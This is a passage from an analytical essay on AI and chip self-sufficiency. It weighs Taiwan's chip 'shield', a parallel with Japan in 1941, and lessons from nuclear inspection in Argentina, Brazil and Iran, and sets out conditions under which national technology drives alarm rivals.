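| Both countries only a little | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |

China's reliance on Taiwanese chips falls if it makes its own or if the United States stops it from buying them, so Chinese self-sufficiency and export controls weaken the shield in the same way. The value of *w* is probably low in ordinary commercial competition, but it would rise if Beijing came to believe that whoever led in AI would dominate everyone else.

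By the same formula, American self-sufficiency gives China less to gain from destroying Taiwan's factories. But the formula omits that it also gives the United States less reason to defend them. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America needs from Taiwan come from factories in the United States. Taiwan's government refused. The formula also omits the human and economic costs of a war and Beijing's political aims, all of which may matter more than chips.

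Mulder sees a parallel with 1941, though he stresses that the two situations are not yet the same. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands embargoed Japan then, and those three and Japan now restrict China's access to chips. Japan's leaders expected their position to worsen every year, so they preferred to fight early. A China that expected to fall ever further behind in AI might feel similar pressure. In that respect, a successful Chinese chip industry could make war less likely, because it would give Beijing a reason to wait.

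Chip factories would be much less useful to an invader than oil fields. Japan repaired many of the oil wells it captured and had restored much of their output by 1943. TSMC's factories need foreign machines, parts, software and engineers, so China could not expect to keep them running after an invasion. Seizing Taiwan would be more likely to deprive the United States of chips than to supply China with them.

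### Conditions that separate the cases

Inspection also matters, and the best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s the United States tightened its supply of enriched uranium, and Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, each secretly developed the ability to enrich its own, using technology that can also produce material for bombs. Their presidents began visiting each other's plants in the 1980s, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors still check both countries. Neither country built a bomb. Iran, by contrast, kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until exiles revealed it in 2002. Later inspections never fully removed the suspicion, and Israel and the United States bombed the site in 2025.

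The table lists five conditions that help explain why some drives for self-sufficiency alarmed rivals and others did not. Cells marked E have good evidence for both the reaction and its cause. In cells marked I, the events are real but the cause is inferred. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Condition | Caused little alarm | Caused alarm or imitation | Likely parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
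| What the country builds | Extra supply: Swiss crops from 1940 (I) | Barriers to supply: rice export bans in 2007–08 (E) | Storing open models is calmer than withholding models or buying up scarce chips |
| Whether it can threaten others | Galileo's civilian signals, once they no longer hindered American jamming (E) | China's advanced chips, which the United States restricted over their military uses (E) | Computing for hospitals is calmer than frontier training or cyber attack |
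| Whether outsiders can inspect it | Argentine and Brazilian uranium enrichment from 1991 (E) | Iran's hidden plant at Natanz (E) | Rivals worry less if they can check a data centre's size and use |
| Whether countries share it | Galileo and GPS after 2004 (E) | BeiDou's expansion after Europe excluded China from parts of Galileo (I) | A joint project adds one competitor where separate ones add several |
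| Whether it answers a real cut-off | Qatar's dairy farms after the 2017 blockade (I) | Philippine rice purchases in 2008, despite ample private stocks (E) | A backup for models that a supplier has already withdrawn looks defensive |

These conditions can conflict. China's chip drive since 2022 responds to a real cut-off, but that has done little to reassure its rivals, who can't inspect it and fear its military uses. A joint European frontier model would be shared and would respond to the order of June 2026, but it could still threaten others if it were good at finding flaws in their software. The South American case suggests that inspection can reassure rivals even when the technology is dangerous, at least when both governments want to end their rivalry. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither lets the other inspect its data centres.
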